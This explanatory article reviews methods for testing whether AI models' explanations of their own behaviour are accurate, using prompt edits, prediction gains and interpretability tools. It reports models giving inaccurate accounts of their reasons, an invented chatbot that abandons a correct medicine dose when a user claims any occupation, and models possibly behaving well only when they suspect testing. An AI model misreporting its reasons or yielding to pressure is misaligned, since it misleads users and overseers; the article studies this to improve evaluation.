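Precision and generality both depend on which questions the tester samples. Suppose a chatbot says it gives in to experts, and this description correctly predicts its behaviour in 95% of conversations about medicine but only 50% of those about engineering. Precision is 90.5% if nine in ten test conversations are about medicine and the rest are about engineering, but 72.5% if they are split evenly. Generality would probably be higher with the even split, because the conversations are more varied. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users and developers should choose the distribution they care about.

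Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of editing the same questions, such as replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some". They measured how much a model's explanation helped an AI judge predict the model's answers. For a weaker judge, explanations usually helped most when the edit replaced a key word. For a stronger judge, they helped most with several types of edit, including changes to words such as "all" and "some". Someone comparing explanations could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which edits and which judge they used.

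Hong and Roth also tested 28 people. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations can make people think they understand a model much better than they do.

### How much of the success comes from the explanation?

High precision doesn't prove that an explanation is useful, because people may be able to predict the model's answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask a second model to predict the answers both with and without the explanation:

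normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, because it removes 30% of the errors.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on real records such as descriptions of patients or employees. It compared each record with others that differed in at most two features, rather than with invented edits, to avoid impossible combinations. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes records, so the overall figure depends on the mix of tasks.

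The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. Each row of the table shows the average for three models from one family.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
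| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than other models' explanations, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain came from information another model could supply. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern with step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 percentage points and of other models' answers by 18.

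If an explanation doesn't improve predictions, it may be wrong, too vague to apply to the edits, or accurate but already obvious to the predictor. If it does improve them, the tester still doesn't know whether it describes the real cause. The tester can compare it with another model's explanation, which works much like a generic-subject control, to see how much of the improvement could come from general knowledge about the task.

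### Making the edit

The most direct way to test a claim about a cause is to change only that cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such experiments in a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and an AI investigator looks for surprising behaviour. The investigator then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt in each case and collects new responses after each edit. Another model counts how often the behaviour appears, and a judge then rates how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

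In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The calculation was the same, so Gemma seems to have relied on what "max" and "min" usually mean.

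The other edits helped to rule out rival explanations.

| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The error was just as common without the surrounding code, so that code can't explain it. Neither name is enough to explain it on its own. The error almost disappeared when only "min" changed, so "Gemma misreads the word 'max'" is an inadequate description, even though it would have fitted the main experiment.

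Editing a prompt can also provide evidence against a model's stated reason. When Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's fame was therefore not enough to explain the choice, though it could still have contributed. The investigator could test that by putting an obscure show first.

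If changing the supposed cause doesn't change the behaviour, the description is wrong for that prompt, unless something else would have produced the same behaviour anyway. A large effect doesn't prove the description is right, because an edit can change more than the tester intended. For example, removing a sentence also shortens the prompt. The effect may also occur only with that prompt, just as a description of how two models differ can fail in other contexts.

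Thirty responses are enough to detect a fall from 26 to 1, but they could miss a rare behaviour altogether.

### Can tools that read the network predict the result?

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. An *activation oracle* answers questions about the activity. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes in words the activity at a chosen token. A *sparse autoencoder* lists the active features with their descriptions.

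Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers compared its performance with and without each tool on 1,294 claims about Gemma, using AUC to measure how well its estimates separated true claims from false ones.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
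| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions about Gemma. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but almost never how they were connected. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit made a difference.

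The choice of claims limits this finding. Filters removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that another agent could not reproduce. The filters didn't cause the result, because the tools didn't help on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims either. But even that set contained only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses, and it left out edits with medium-sized effects, between 15 and 50 percentage points.

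The investigator proposed possible causes after reading the prompts and responses, so the test probably favours causes that are visible in the text, where tools that read the network are least useful. The researchers also excluded tools that alter internal activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment. The result is evidence against relying on these three tools to predict the effects of edits, but it doesn't show that they can't find hidden causes. Earlier studies found similar tools useful for uncovering behaviours that researchers had trained into a model.

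The choice of behaviours may also explain why self-explanations did badly in this study. The original Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help other models predict the effects of edits, whereas Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations improved predictions for every model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of the tasks. Mayne and colleagues asked for explanations of classifications based on a few listed features, while CHIVE collected mistakes and odd behaviour from open-ended conversations.

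### Applying the tests to one self-report

Suppose a chatbot gives the correct dose of a medicine, the user replies "I'm a doctor and that's wrong", and the chatbot changes its answer. When the tester asks why, the chatbot says it deferred to the user's medical expertise. If that explanation is right, the chatbot should give in much less often when the user doesn't claim to be a doctor. The tester writes down this prediction before running any tests. The chatbot's results below are invented.

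A tester can detect a spurious description by including cases where there is nothing to find. For example, the tester collects 20 conversations in which a user's claim to be a doctor made the chatbot more likely to give in and 20 similar ones in which it made no difference, then asks the chatbot the same question about each. The chatbot cites the user's expertise in 17 of the conversations where the claim mattered and in 4 of those where it didn't. It passes because its answer depends on whether the claim had an effect.

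Spurious descriptions can be hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain another model's verdicts on personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, including the half where removing the opinion made little or no difference to the verdict.

The 17 and 4 also show how far to trust the self-report. When the chatbot cites expertise, it is right 81% of the time if the claim matters in half of all such conversations, but only 32% of the time if the claim matters in one in ten.

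**Different examples.** The tester adds four other conversations in which the chatbot says it gave in to be polite, then asks the original question again. In 30 attempts with these examples and 30 without, the chatbot cites expertise 24 and 26 times respectively. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the description passes again. If the chatbot had switched to citing politeness, the tester would have had to find out which answer, if either, was right.

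The tester prepares 100 edited conversations that vary the topic, the tone and whether the user claims to be a doctor. A second model predicts whether the chatbot will give in, and the tester compares the predictions with what the chatbot does. The predictions are 70% accurate without an explanation, 82% with the chatbot's explanation and 80% with another model's. The normalised gains are 40% and 33%, so the chatbot's explanation is useful, but another model's explanation provides most of the same benefit.

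**The edit.** Finally, the tester changes the user's objection in the original conversation and collects 30 replies to each version.

| User's objection | Chatbot gives in |
|---|---|
| "I'm a doctor and that's wrong" | 24 of 30 |
| "That's wrong" | 9 of 30 |
| "I'm a gardener and that's wrong" | 22 of 30 |

The first two rows support the self-report, and a tester who stopped there would have accepted it. But the chatbot gives in to a gardener almost as often as to a doctor, so medical expertise can't be the main reason. It may give in to anyone who mentions an occupation, or any personal detail. The earlier tests didn't reveal this because none of their conversations included a user with an irrelevant occupation, the example needed to check whether expertise mattered.

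The tester can now revise the description, but needs new conversations to test the revision, since it is based on the old ones. The new conversations should cover other subjects and occupations, and include personal details unrelated to work.

Someone who can make these edits can see their effects without the self-report. The tests are more useful as a guide to cases where nobody can make a clean edit, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. If a way of asking gives wrong answers where the tester can check them, the tester has little reason to trust it elsewhere. Even when the answers are right, the tester still has to assume that the cases nobody can check resemble the ones in the test.
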